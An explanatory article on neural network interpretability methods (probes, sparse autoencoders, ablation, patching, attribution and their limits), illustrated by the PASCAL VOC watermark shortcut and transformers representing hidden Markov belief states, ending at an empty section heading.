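# How inputs, internal features and behaviour relate in neural network interpretability

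## What is meant by inputs, features and behaviour

Neural network interpretability is the study of what trained neural networks have learned and why they produce the outputs they do. It is needed because engineers do not specify what a network learns, as Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) observe in *Understanding AI from the Inside*. Engineers choose the network's architecture, its training data and the procedure that adjusts its parameters. Training then produces a long calculation that nobody wrote, but that anyone with a copy of the network can rerun and inspect number by number.

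Researchers can study that calculation by changing the input and seeing what difference it makes, by examining the numbers the network computes along the way, or by collecting outputs and looking for patterns. A finding of one kind does not necessarily prove a claim of another kind.

### From tokens to probabilities

Much of today's interpretability research concerns transformers, the architecture behind language models such as ChatGPT and Claude. These models take a text and return a probability for every possible next piece of text.

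The first step splits the text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words. The splits can be surprising: Lincroft, Chan and colleagues (2026), in *PatchLens*, note that one Llama model needs four tokens for "Colosseum". The network then looks up a vector, a long list of numbers, for each token, and a stack of layers updates these vectors. Each layer has two parts. Attention brings in information from other positions in the text. A multilayer perceptron (MLP) then transforms the vector at each position separately. Both parts add their results to the existing vector, so that, apart from a rescaling step,

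new vector = old vector + attention output + MLP output.

This running vector at each position is called the residual stream. At any depth, it equals the token's starting vector plus everything the layers so far have added.

In these models, attention lets each position draw only on itself and earlier positions. After the last layer, an "unembedding" step converts the vector at the final position into a score for every token in the vocabulary, and the scores into probabilities. To write a whole sentence, the software repeatedly picks a token, appends it to the input and runs the network again.

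### One function, three questions

Pick any layer and cut the calculation there. Write x for the input, h(x) for the activations at the cut, and g for everything the network does afterwards. The output is then

y = g(h(x)).

Activations are the numbers, or vectors of numbers, that a network computes internally while processing an input. Residual-stream vectors are one example. The cut works for other networks too, such as an image classifier in which x is a grid of pixels and y a list of probabilities for "dog", "bus" and so on. It separates three questions:

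- How does y depend on the parts of x? Input-level analysis studies which parts of an input, or which changes to it, affect the output. It can ask the same about the activations h(x).
- What does h(x) represent, and what does it cause? This is feature-level analysis. A feature is a direction or unit in activation space that stands for some property, such as "this text is in French".
- What does y do across many x? Behavioural analysis studies outputs over many inputs without looking inside the network.

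Other divisions exist. For example, Bereska and Gavves (2024) count four approaches in *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety*. The formula is useful because it shows the limits of each kind of evidence. Behavioural analysis measures only the combined function g(h(x)). Applying any reversible transformation to h(x) and undoing it at the start of g would leave every output unchanged, so outputs alone cannot determine what form the activations take.

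The word "feature" has several meanings in interpretability research. In the attribution literature, a feature is a part of the input. Zhang, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability*, give pixels and tokens as examples. Researchers who study activations use the word for something inside the network, but they disagree on what. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) lists single neurons, directions in activation space and nodes of a circuit (a subset of components proposed as the mechanism of one behaviour) among the current meanings. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (2025) connects the confusion to philosophers' distinction between the vehicle of a representation (the internal item that carries it) and its content (what it is about). For example, "French" is a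 content, and a direction in the residual stream could be its vehicle. Calling pixels and tokens "input elements" allows "feature" to be reserved for the vehicle.

Even calling a feature a "direction" is a simplification. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) describes many properties that researchers have found along straight lines in activation space, but also some exceptions. For example, some language models represent the days of the week in a circle.

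### Why h has to cover every position

For a transformer, h(x) must include the vectors at every token position of the chosen layer. At intermediate layers, the vector at the last position can't be treated as the network's summary of the text, even though the prediction comes out at that position, because attention in later layers still draws on the other positions.

In an example from Lincroft and colleagues, a model completes "The Colosseum is in the city of" with "Rome". If a researcher copies the layer-20 vector at the word "Tower" from a run on a prompt about the Eiffel Tower and pastes it into layer 20 of the Colosseum run at the matching position, the model answers "Paris" instead. The swap doesn't change the layer-20 vector at the last position, so that vector cannot determine the answer alone.

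The last position's vector determines the next-token probabilities on its own only after the final layer. *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues, 2025) seems to contradict this. It proves that, under standard assumptions about architecture and training, two different prompts almost surely lead to different vectors at the last position. It also reports billions of comparisons on six language models, which found no two prompts with the same vector. In principle, then, that one vector identifies the entire prompt, but before the final layer the model still needs the vectors at other positions to compute its output.

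### The tools

The simplest tool is the behavioural test, in which a researcher feeds in many inputs and scores the outputs. To check a language model's grammar, the researcher might write a thousand openings like "The keys to the cabinet" and count how often the model gives "are" a higher probability than "is".

Attribution assigns each input element a score for how much it contributed to one output. The occlusion method covers one region of a photograph at a time with a grey square and records how far the probability of "dog" falls. It needs a separate run for each region and can miss elements that matter jointly. For example, if either of the dog's ears is enough for the network to recognise it, covering one ear changes little. Gradient methods use the derivative of the output with respect to each pixel, which measures sensitivity to small changes and gives all the scores in one or a few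 passes. The same calculations apply to internal components, so researchers also speak of attributing an output to a feature.

A probe is a small classifier or regression model that researchers train to predict a property from a network's activations, without changing the network. For example, they might record the activation vector at one layer for each of ten thousand words, label the words as nouns or verbs, and fit a linear classifier. If the classifier labels new words correctly, part of speech can be decoded from that layer.

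A probe can find only what someone thought to look for, whereas a sparse autoencoder (SAE) is trained without labels. An SAE is a second network that learns to express each activation vector as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary, which it also learns. The dictionary can hold more features than the vector has dimensions, in line with the superposition hypothesis that networks represent more features than they have dimensions. People then work out what each feature stands for, usually from the texts that activate it most. For example, one SAE trained on Claude 3 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from 2024, had a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge.

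With the remaining tools, researchers intervene. They overwrite activations partway through a run and let g finish the calculation from the altered values.

Ablation removes something. The crude version sets a component's output to zero, or to its average over a dataset, and looks for what breaks. A finer version removes one direction w from the activations and leaves the rest alone:

h′ = h − (h·w / w·w) w.

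If w is the direction that a part-of-speech probe found, the researcher can check whether the model's next-word predictions get worse without it.

Steering strengthens or weakens a feature by adding a multiple of its direction v to the activation h, so that h′ = h + αv, where α sets the strength. When researchers strengthened the Golden Gate Bridge feature, the model wrote more about the bridge.

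Activation patching replaces activations from one run with those from another, as in the swap of "Tower" into the Colosseum prompt. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, generally prefer it to ablation because it is more selective. The activations for "The Colosseum is in" carry several facts, including that the sentence is English, that it states a location and that the landmark is the Colosseum. Ablation can disturb any of these. Patching from "The Louvre is in" changes only the landmark, and patching from an Italian version changes only the language. Because of this selectivity, patching cannot reveal the parts of a network that treat both prompts alike.

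| Tool | What the researcher changes | What the researcher observes |
|---|---|---|
| Behavioural test | x, from one test item to the next | y |
| Attribution to input elements | x in occlusion; nothing in gradient methods | y, or its gradient |
| Probe | nothing | h, alongside known labels for x |
| Sparse autoencoder | nothing | h, and which x activate each feature |
| Ablation | h | y |
| Steering | h | y |
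| Activation patching | h, using values from another x | y |

### Responding, decodable and used

An SAE feature responds to French if it is strongly active on French text and inactive on everything else. Researchers establish this by varying x and observing one part of h.

A threshold on that feature works as a probe, so French is decodable. But a property may also be decodable at a layer where no single feature responds to it, because a probe can combine hundreds of weak signals.

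Neither claim implies that the network uses the information, for example to continue the text in French. Testing that requires changing h and checking whether y changes as predicted. Some authors, including Barez and colleagues, call something a feature only if it is causally relevant to behaviour. Others do not require this. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) points out that a network does not necessarily use a feature just because people can describe it well.

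If the last position's vector identifies the whole prompt, a powerful enough probe can in principle recover every property of the prompt from it, so decodability alone is a weak finding. A simple probe's success is more informative, but the probe may have succeeded for the wrong reason. *Beyond Decodability* (2026) gives the example of a probe for grammatical category that detects which word is present and gets the category from that. One common check is to train the same probe on randomly assigned labels. If it does nearly as well on those, its accuracy on the real labels means little.

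Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, trained a 12-layer vision transformer to count between one and ten black shapes in simple images until it made no errors. This kind of network cuts an image into patches and treats each patch like a token. It takes its final answer from an extra position called the CLS token. Huang and Chang used linear probes to test where the count was decodable and patching to test where it affected the answer.

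The layers and positions where probes recovered the count did not match those where patching changed the answer. At the CLS token, probes were over 90% accurate by the middle layers, but patching that vector changed the answer only in the final layers. At the positions of the shapes, probes were over 90% accurate in the final layers, but patching there had no effect. Patching did work at these positions in the middle layers, where probes were much less accurate. Moving one shape's vector from a two-shape image into a one-shape image changed the answer from 1 to 2, even though that shape was present in both images.

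The experiment used one small network and artificial images, and a non-linear probe might have recovered more from the middle layers. The patching results suggest that the vectors in those layers did not hold an accurate count. When the original image had three shapes, transplanting one shape's vector into a one-shape image raised the answer to 2 but never to 3. Something in the vectors moved the answer towards the original image's count, but it would be an overstatement to say that the network uses a count stored there. Still, the experiment shows that neither measurement can replace the other.

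Heimersheim and Nanda distinguish two kinds of intervention result. Restoring an activation in a run on an altered prompt tests whether it is sufficient to bring the behaviour back, while corrupting it in a normal run tests whether it is necessary. If a behaviour needs both component A and component B, restoring A alone has no effect, but corrupting A alone removes the behaviour. If either component is enough, restoring A brings the behaviour back, but corrupting A changes nothing and makes it look irrelevant. Real networks contain such backups. In one study they cite, other components compensated for about 70% of the effect lost when researchers disabled the original one. So when ablating a feature doesn't change the behaviour, that is poor evidence that the network doesn't use it.

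Steering can mislead in the opposite direction, because adding a large vector to the residual stream may disturb several features at once or drive the output through a pathway that plays no part in the behaviour under study. Barez and colleagues therefore treat successful steering as evidence of causal influence, not as an explanation of the mechanism. A researcher who makes a model write in French by adding a vector has learned that the vector's direction can change the output language. To find out whether the model relies on that direction when it reads ordinary French text, the researcher would need to run an ablation or a patch on such text.

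## A photo classifier that relied on a watermark

PASCAL VOC 2007 is a collection of 9,963 photographs that researchers used for years to compare image classifiers. About a fifth of its horse photos carry a copyright tag near the bottom left corner. Nobody seems to have noticed the tags until Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues used attribution to check what two classifiers relied on (*Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, 2019).

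One classifier was a deep neural network that had already been trained on ImageNet, a much larger collection. The other was a linear classifier applied to a Fisher vector, a long list of statistics summarising small patches of the image. The network was clearly better across all 20 kinds of object, but the two were almost level on horses. Their average precision, which measures how well a classifier ranks photos with a horse above photos without one, was 81.6% for the network and 80.5% for the Fisher vector classifier.

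To explain single decisions, Lapuschkin and colleagues used layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP). LRP starts from the output score and works backwards, dividing each unit's relevance among the units that fed into it. If z_ij is the amount that unit i contributed to unit j, then unit i receives

R_i = Σ_j (z_ij / Σ_k z_kj) R_j.

Each step preserves the total, so the pixels' scores add up to the output score. A heatmap shows these scores as colours over the photo.

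For one horse photo, the network's heatmap highlighted the horse and its rider, while the Fisher vector classifier's heatmap highlighted the corner with the tag. When the researchers edited the tag out, the Fisher vector classifier no longer detected a horse, while the network's output hardly changed. They also pasted the tag onto a picture of a sports car on a meadow. The Fisher vector classifier had correctly found no horse in the original picture, but it detected one in the edited version.

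Psychologists call this kind of success a Clever Hans effect, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reacting to its trainer. The benchmark could not reveal the classifier's reliance on the watermark, because the watermark appears in both the training and test photos.

A few examples are not enough to establish how common a strategy is, so the researchers also computed heatmaps for all the horse photos and automatically grouped similar ones. Of the four groups they found, one centred on horses and riders, one on hurdles and other show-jumping scenery, and two on the tag, one in portrait photos and the other in landscape photos.

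Neural networks can learn such shortcuts too. The same grouping method showed that the deep network recognised aeroplanes partly by the padding that the software added to make photos square, which was usually plain blue for aeroplanes. Changing the padding strongly affected the output. *How Much Can I Trust You?* (2020) reports that when a different deep network was trained on the PASCAL photos, the tag again had high relevance for "horse".

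### Where the evidence is and what the network recognises there

A heatmap shows where in the image the evidence for an answer lies, but not which property of that region matters. In the horse photos, the classifier could be relying on the watermark's letters, their brightness or the sharp edges they create.

*Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) uses a dataset of face photos with a watermark planted in the bottom right corner of each. The watermark is usually bolder on smiling faces. A heatmap can correctly highlight that corner, but a viewer may still conclude that the watermark's presence matters when the useful clue is its boldness. In *Diagnosing AI Explanation Methods with Folk Concepts of Behavior* (2022), Jacovi, Bastings and colleagues argue more generally that if an explanation leaves out how a system represents its input,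 people fill in that part themselves and may get it wrong.

In *From Attribution Maps to Human-Understandable Explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation*, Achtibat, Dreyer and colleagues (2022) run LRP's backward pass but let relevance flow only through chosen internal units, such as one filter of an image network. This method, concept relevance propagation (CRP), gives a separate heatmap for each filter. To find out what a filter stands for, they collect the images in which it was most relevant to the output, rather than those that activate it most, because a filter can be strongly active without contributing to the output.

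The method was applied to a network trained on ImageNet, using a photo of a safe with a watermark across the middle. The ordinary heatmap highlighted the band containing the watermark. The images that most activated the filters responsible suggested that these filters responded to white strokes. The images in which the filters were most relevant more specifically showed written characters.

Achtibat and colleagues then set the 20 most relevant filters to zero, one after another. The filters helped the network, but it could recognise the safe without them. Heatmaps had highlighted a watermark in both the horse photo and the safe photo, but it took an intervention to discover that only the horse classifier depended on it for its answer.

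Looking inside the network also showed that one of the filters was relevant to other classes with watermarked photos, including "whistle", "mop" and "can opener". Tests on safes would have missed this. The filter also had legitimate uses, such as detecting a puma's whiskers or the threads of a spider's web, so deleting it to remove the shortcut could make the network worse at recognising pumas.

The pasting test is behavioural evidence that the tag was enough to change the classifier's output from "no horse" to "horse" in that picture. Removing the tag from the horse photo showed that the classifier needed it to label that photo "horse". Neither edit identifies the internal features involved. Someone had to suspect the tag before trying either edit, and the heatmap gave them a reason to.

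Heatmaps are less reliable when people have to interpret them unaided. In a user study, Achtibat and colleagues trained two classifiers, one of which had learned to use a black border around the image. Participants saw explanations and judged whether the border had affected the prediction. With CRP, they correctly identified 89% of the cases where the border had an effect and 73% of those where it did not. With integrated gradients, a widely used attribution method, the figures were 54% and 50%, close to chance, but the participants who saw these explanations reported the highest confidence. All participants knew which artefact to look for, so the study does not show how well CRP helps people discover an unknown one.

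### Integrated gradients and SHAP

Integrated gradients and SHAP both compare the input x with a baseline b, such as an all-black image. Their mathematical guarantees made them look more trustworthy than a plain gradient.

Integrated gradients moves in a straight line from the baseline to the input and adds up the gradient along the way. The score of input element j is

IG_j = (x_j − b_j) ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂x_j (b + α(x − b)) dα.

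SHAP uses an idea from game theory, the Shapley value. It starts from the baseline and switches the input elements to their actual values one at a time. The SHAP score of element j is the change in the output when that element switches, averaged over all possible orders of switching. If the baseline is a whole dataset instead of one example, the score is also averaged over the dataset.

Two properties matter for what follows:

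- *Completeness*: the scores of all the input elements add up to f(x) − f(b), or to f(x) minus the average output if the baseline is a dataset.
- *Linearity*: if f is a sum of separate functions, f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + …, then element j gets the same score as it would if f_j were the whole model.

The earlier example of a dog's two ears shows the appeal of completeness. Let x₁ and x₂ each be 1 if the corresponding ear is visible and 0 if it isn't, and let f = x₁ + x₂ − x₁x₂. Then f is 1 if at least one ear is visible and 0 if neither is. When both are visible, occlusion gives each ear a score of 0. Integrated gradients and SHAP, with a baseline of no ears, give each ear ½. These two scores add up to 1, the difference in f between seeing both ears and seeing neither.

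Each ear has a positive score, even though hiding just one ear would not change the output. The scores divide credit for an output among parts of the input, but they don't predict how the output would change if the input changed.

### Why the scores do not predict responses

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, proved that this problem is general. The core of it is visible with a single input element, a baseline of 0 and an input of 1. Completeness then leaves no choice: the score has to be f(1) − f(0). Consider three models:

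| Model | f(0) | f(1) | Score | Slope at 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| f(x) = x | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| f(x) = 3x − 2x² | 0 | 1 | 1 | −1 |
| f(x) = ½ + \|x − ½\| | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The models x and 3x − 2x² receive the same positive score, but raising the input from 1 to 1.1 raises the first model's output to 1.1 and lowers the second's to 0.88. A positive score therefore does not mean that increasing the input increases the output. The output can also depend on the input when the score is zero. For example, ½ + |x − ½| has a score of 0 but is identical to x for every input above ½. LRP has the same problem because its scores add up to f(x), so with one input element the score would be f(1) whatever the slope.

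The theorem extends this to models with many input elements. Suppose a user wants to decide between two hypotheses about how the output responds when x_j moves within some distance of its current value, for example that it rises or that it falls. The user sees only the scores from a complete and linear method. *Specificity* is the probability of keeping the first hypothesis when it is true, and *sensitivity* is the probability of rejecting it when the second is true, each taken for the least favourable model. Then, for any decision rule,

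specificity + sensitivity ≤ 1.

Tossing a coin already achieves 1.

The theorem assumes that the baseline puts some weight outside the neighbourhood the user is asking about, and that the class of possible models is rich enough to combine the behaviour in question near x with straight-line pieces elsewhere. Neural networks of moderate size meet the second assumption, but linear models do not, and for those the scores are informative. The proof keeps the function fixed near x and changes its slope further away until the score takes any chosen value. Linearity ensures that this works for one input element without affecting the others.

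This worst-case result means that the scores alone cannot justify a conclusion about the response, though the conclusion could still be right for some trained networks. Training might produce mostly well-behaved functions. To check, Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten networks on each of eight datasets and changed single input elements by up to 10% of their range. In almost every experiment, integrated gradients and SHAP did little better than guessing at predicting the direction of the response or whether it would be sizeable. Plain gradients, which are not complete, did much better on some of the tabular datasets. On images, every method they tried performed close to guessing.

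The image result concerned individual pixels, and a watermark covers many, so the result is weaker evidence against heatmaps than it sounds. But the theorem also covers groups of input elements, so choosing a larger region does not by itself restore the guarantee.

### Asking the model directly

Bilodeau and colleagues also suggest making a particular change to the input and running the model to see how the output responds. In the one-dimensional example, evaluating each model at 0.9 and 1.1 shows the direction of its response. Pasting the tag onto the car tests the classifier in the same way.

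Vaguer questions take more trials to answer. Suppose a user wants to know whether changing some pixels by up to 5% can ever move the output by more than 1%, and knows that the output never changes faster than the input. By the paper's formula, five random trials are enough to detect a sensitive model over 90% of the time when only one pixel varies. When ten pixels vary together, roughly 20,000 trials are needed. The number of trials grows exponentially with the number of pixels, so nobody can search a whole photograph this way.

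Researchers can still use a heatmap to choose which of the many possible edits to try first, even though the theorem shows that they cannot infer a model's responses from the attribution scores. If the heatmap highlights the wrong region, they waste a test, and if it misses the right one, they may not discover a shortcut.

### Explanations of untrained networks

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) describes a 2018 study in which Adebayo and colleagues replaced a network's trained weights with random numbers and found that some heatmaps still looked plausible. A heatmap that hardly changes after this replacement cannot be showing what the network learned.

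*Dead Salmons* is named after a 2009 demonstration in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. They found apparent responses in its brain because the standard analysis ran many statistical tests without correcting for their number. The paper collects similar results from interpretability, where researchers have obtained plausible explanations of randomly initialised networks using attribution, probes, sparse autoencoders and even intervention-based methods.

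Its proposed remedy is to run the same analysis on many copies of the network with random weights. Let T be a measure of how good the explanation looks, such as a probe's accuracy. With B random copies, the p-value is

p = (1 + number of random copies that score at least T) / (B + 1).

*Dead Salmons* applies this test to probes on BERT, a language model from 2018. At every layer, probes that separated positive from negative film reviews did far better than guessing, but the test could not distinguish them from probes on 100 randomised copies of the model. For grammatical categories, only probes on the middle layers passed. The other layers may still contain grammatical information, because much of it is already present in the vectors for individual tokens and random layers preserve it. The comparison separates what the trained network adds from what was already there.

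A third experiment shows that the test can also support a claim. Probes on a small language model predicted the latitude and longitude of places from their names. They explained about 45% of the variation using only the token vectors, before any layer had processed them, and 38% after layers with random weights. Probes on the trained layers did slightly better than those on the random ones, and by the final layers the gap was statistically clear. So the layers had learned something about geography, but less than the probes' raw accuracy suggests.

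*Dead Salmons* calls this test a low bar. Passing shows that an explanation depends on training in some way, but incompatible explanations, such as different circuits, may pass equally well. The pasting test is less vulnerable to this problem because it compares two outputs of the trained classifier rather than judging how good an explanation looks.

### Correlated inputs and causal effects

Tags and horses occurred together in the PASCAL photos, so a classifier could score well by relying on either. In *The Attribution Impossibility*, Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026) study how such correlations affect rankings of input elements by importance. They prove that no ranking can at once be faithful to each model, stable across retraining, and complete. "Complete" here means that the ranking orders every pair of elements, not that the scores add up.

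If two correlated input elements are interchangeable, some training runs will produce a model that relies more on the first, and others a model that relies more on the second. A faithful ranking of the two elements therefore has to differ between these models. The proof assistant Lean has checked this argument.

Caraker and colleagues found such unstable rankings in 68% of 77 public datasets. In their example, a lender's model uses both income and the ratio of debt to income, and retraining it with a different random seed can change which of the two appears to be the main reason for refusing a loan. Averaging SHAP scores over at least 25 retrained models makes these reversals rare, but interchangeable input elements are then tied in the ranking.

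A finding about one trained model may not hold for the next, even with the same data and architecture. This can happen even when SHAP's calculations are correct for each model. A lender or researcher who retrains a classifier would have to repeat the pasting test as well.

Correlation also affects what a score means for a single model. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, distinguish two versions of SHAP by how they treat an input element not yet switched on. The marginal version fills it in from the baseline data, ignoring the other elements. The conditional version fills it in with values that are likely given the elements already switched on. The two agree in general only if the input elements are independent.

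Imagine a classifier that outputs 1 if a photo has the tag and 0 otherwise, and ignores horses entirely. Half the photos have both a horse and a tag, and the other half have neither. For a photo with both, the average output is ½, so the scores have to add up to ½:

| | Tag | Horse |
|---|---|---|
| Marginal SHAP | ½ | 0 |
| Conditional SHAP | ¼ | ¼ |
| Change in output from removing it alone | 1 | 0 |

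Conditional SHAP gives the horse half of the credit because every horse photo in this dataset has a tag. This describes the data correctly, but a researcher who took it for a causal effect would wrongly conclude that the classifier uses horses. Marginal SHAP identifies the tag, but the tag's score still does not equal the change that removing it would cause.

Sarpong and Commey warn that most attribution methods measure associations relative to some reference distribution, and that treating these associations as causal effects requires further assumptions about how the data arose. Even a direct query, such as changing the income entry in the lender's model, shows only how the model responds to that change. If an applicant's income really rose, their debt-to-income ratio would also fall, so two of the model's inputs would change instead of one.

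## A transformer trained on a known random process

In *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024) trained small transformers on sequences from simple random processes that they had defined themselves. For any sequence, they could therefore calculate the correct next-token probabilities and everything a perfect predictor would need to know about the sequence, and compare both with the network's activations. Nobody can write down what the activations of a photo classifier should represent, so the same comparison isn't possible there.

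### Belief states

The processes were hidden Markov models (HMMs). An HMM moves at random between states and emits a token with each move. An observer sees the tokens but not the states. Each token x has a matrix T_x, whose entry in row i and column j is the probability that the HMM, when in state i, emits x and moves to state j.

An observer who knows these matrices can keep track of how probable each hidden state is. This list of probabilities, η, is the observer's belief state. When token x arrives, Bayes' rule turns it into

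η′ = ηT_x / (ηT_x **1**),

where **1** is a column of ones. The numerator gives, for each state, the probability that the process emitted x and is now in that state. Dividing by the total makes the new probabilities add up to 1.

The paper's introductory example is the Zero-One-Random process, which emits a 0, then a 1, then a random bit, and repeats. Its hidden states are S₀ (about to emit the fixed 0), S₁ (about to emit the fixed 1) and S_R (about to emit the random bit). Write the belief state as (p₀, p₁, p_R). An observer who starts watching at an unknown point in the cycle begins with (⅓, ⅓, ⅓). The probability that the next token is 0 is p₀ + p_R/2, and the update rule becomes

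after a 0: (p_R/2, p₀, 0) / (p₀ + p_R/2)

after a 1: (p_R/2, 0, p₁) / (p₁ + p_R/2).

Suppose the observer sees "10". The 1 changes the belief state to (⅓, 0, ⅔), because it is twice as likely to be the fixed 1 as a random bit. The 0 then changes it to (½, ½, 0). If the observer sees "01" instead, the 0 leads to (⅓, ⅔, 0) and the 1 to (0, 0, 1). The random bit always follows the fixed 1, so a 1 straight after a 0 must be the fixed 1, and the observer now knows that the random bit comes next.

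| Tokens seen | Belief state (p₀, p₁, p_R) | Next token is 0 | Token after that is 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | (⅓, ⅓, ⅓) | ½ | ½ |
| 10 | (½, ½, 0) | ½ | ¼ |
| 01 | (0, 0, 1) | ½ | 1 |

All three belief states give the same prediction for the next token, but they differ about the token after it. After "10", the process is in S₀ or S₁ with equal probability. One step later it will be in S₁, which always emits 1, or in S_R, which emits 0 half the time, so the second token is 0 with probability ¼. After "01", the next token is the random bit, and the token after it is always 0.

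### Sequences, belief states and predictions

Many sequences can lead to the same belief state. The Zero-One-Random process can produce 24 different sequences of nine tokens. Each leaves the observer certain of the current hidden state, so together they lead to only three belief states. Shorter sequences can leave the observer less certain, which adds four more belief states, for a total of seven. These seven give only five different next-token predictions, because the three belief states in the table share one.

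*Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025), like several other works, defines belief states without mentioning HMMs. It defines a belief state as any summary of a sequence that predicts all future tokens as well as the full sequence does. Two sequences with the same belief state have the same probabilities for every continuation. If two sequences have different belief states, and the HMM has no redundant hidden states, some continuation is more likely after one sequence than after the other.

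A behavioural test that compares only next-token probabilities cannot distinguish "10" from "01", even if the network represents them differently. Comparing the probabilities of two-token continuations is enough to distinguish all seven belief states, which is why some behavioural tests use longer continuations.

A network that treated "10" and "01" alike would predict the next token correctly in both cases but make mistakes later. If the next token is 1, the network should then give 0a probability of 50% after "101" and 100% after "011". A recurrent network carries forward only its internal state, so that state has to preserve the difference. The argument is weaker for a transformer, because attention gives it access to earlier positions, from which it can compute the difference when needed. Shai and colleagues therefore only hypothesized that a transformer's activations at each position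 contain the whole belief state.

The hypothesis is that some fixed linear map sends the activations for sequences with the same belief state to the same point, and the activations for sequences with different belief states to different points. Nikolaou and colleagues proved that different prompts almost surely produce different vectors, so the activations themselves will almost surely differ even when the belief state is the same.

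### The Mess3 fractal

The first test used Mess3, an HMM with three hidden states and the tokens A, B and C. At each step, the process stays in its current state with probability 0.9 or moves to each of the other two with probability 0.05. It then emits the letter of its new state with probability 0.85 and each of the other letters with probability 0.075.

An observer of Mess3 never becomes certain which state the process is in. After one A, the first state has a probability of 85%. A second A raises this to 97%, whereas a B lowers it to 36% and makes the second state the most likely, at 59%. There are infinitely many possible belief states. Each is a point in a triangle whose corners each represent certainty about one state, and each new token moves the point according to that token's rule. Applying the three rules repeatedly produces a fractal, a pattern that contains smaller copies of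 itself.

Shai and colleagues trained a transformer with four layers and a 64-dimensional residual stream to predict the next token of Mess3 sequences up to ten tokens long. The training data contained only tokens, not hidden states or belief states. They then recorded the final layer's activation vector a for every possible input and used linear regression to find the matrix W and vector c that made Wa + c as close as possible to the correct belief state. The plotted values of Wa + c formed the fractal.

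With 64 dimensions to work with, a regression might produce the desired shape from almost anything, so the researchers ran several controls:

- They repeated the analysis at different stages of training. The fractal emerged gradually, and the regression error fell as the network's predictions improved.
- They fitted the regression on 20% of the inputs and applied it to the other 80%. The fractal still appeared, with a similar error.
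- They shuffled the belief states, so that each activation vector had the belief state of some other sequence as its target. The regression then sent every input to roughly the centre of the triangle.

The target in the shuffled version was exactly the same fractal, so that version's failure shows that the original result depended on matching each sequence to its own belief state.

Experiments on Mess3 cannot show, however, that the network represents more than next-token probabilities. Each Mess3 belief state gives a different set of these probabilities, and together they form a smaller copy of the same fractal. A network that represented only next-token probabilities could therefore have passed all these tests.

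### Belief states that the next token cannot distinguish

For this reason, Shai and colleagues also trained a transformer on the Random-Random-XOR process. The process emits two random bits, then a third that is 0 if the first two are equal and 1 if they differ, and repeats. It has five hidden states and 36 belief states, many of which share a next-token prediction.

Suppose an observer knows that the latest token began a new group of three. Whether that token was 0 or 1, each of the next two tokens, taken separately, is equally likely to be 0 or 1. Together, however, they must be 00 or 11 after a 0, and 01 or 10 after a 1. A behavioural test would have to look at both tokens jointly to detect this difference.

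The researchers fitted the same kind of regression as before. It failed on each layer alone, including the final one, but recovered the 36 belief states when they joined the activations from all layers into one long vector.

To check that this structure reflected more than next-token prediction, the researchers measured the distance between the network's representations of each pair of belief states. They compared these distances with those between the correct belief states and with those between the correct next-token probabilities. R², the share of variation in one set of distances that the other accounts for, was 0.95 for the belief states and 0.31 for the next-token probabilities.

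The comparison somewhat favours the belief states because the researchers fitted the regression to them. But if the activations had contained only next-token predictions, no regression could have separated belief states that share the same prediction. The regression error also fell as the network got better at predicting the process, so the vector's many dimensions alone do not explain the result.

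### Why the final layer can drop a distinction

A transformer uses the final layer's vector at a given position only to produce the next-token probabilities. Attention at later positions reads the vectors that earlier layers produced. A distinction that matters only for later tokens is therefore useful in the earlier layers, but training does not reward the network for keeping it in the final one.

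This explains why the two processes differ. In Mess3, every difference between belief states changes the next-token probabilities, so all of these differences have to reach the final layer. In Random-Random-XOR, many of them can disappear before the final layer.

Probing only the final layer of the Random-Random-XOR network, or each layer separately, would have led a researcher to conclude wrongly that the network represents little more than its next prediction. The successful regression on all the layers together shows that the information exists across the layers at each position. But no component of a transformer reads all the layers at once, so the regression does not show that any part of the network has access to the information in the form that the regression recovered.

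A network can behave perfectly without representing belief states linearly. Shai and colleagues cite a transformer whose weights Rick Goldstein set by hand. It predicts Random-Random-XOR perfectly, but its activations do not contain the belief states in linear form. Experiments found that trained networks do represent belief states linearly, which correct behaviour alone could not have established.

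### From representation to computation

The regressions show that belief states can be decoded, but not how the network computes them or whether it uses them. Shai and colleagues say that they did not test whether their networks carry out something like Bayes' rule.

*Constrained Belief Updates Explain Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations* (Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues, 2025) examines the computation in single-layer transformers trained on Mess3 processes. Attention gives a different answer from Bayes' rule, which works through a sequence one token at a time, with each update depending on the result of the last. Attention processes all the earlier tokens at once and adds up their contributions.

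The researchers worked out the closest approximation attention could achieve. It starts from the belief state of an observer who has seen nothing, then adds the change that each earlier token would have caused on its own. Older tokens contribute smaller changes, because the process may have moved to another state since. In one of their Mess3 processes, each further step back should multiply a token's influence by 0.55.

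The trained network matched these predictions closely. Its attention weights decayed at the predicted rate and hardly depended on which tokens were present, and each token added a vector pointing towards one corner of the triangle. The activations formed an incorrect fractal after attention, and the correct one only after the MLP. This is much stronger evidence about the mechanism than a regression on the final layer, because the theory also predicted the intermediate fractal, which a perfect observer would never produce.

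Whether a network uses part of its belief state can depend on which output it is producing. In *Erased, Rerouted, or Rescaled?*, Li, Zheng and colleagues (2026) trained small transformers on HMMs whose hidden states combined two variables, then trained them further to answer questions that depended on only one of the two. Afterwards, probes could still recover the next-token-relevant information about the other variable at 98% of the original level. But swapping input sequences that differed only in that variable had 15% of its original effect on the networks' answers. The same networks still used the information when predicting ordinary tokens.

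### Other networks and more complicated processes

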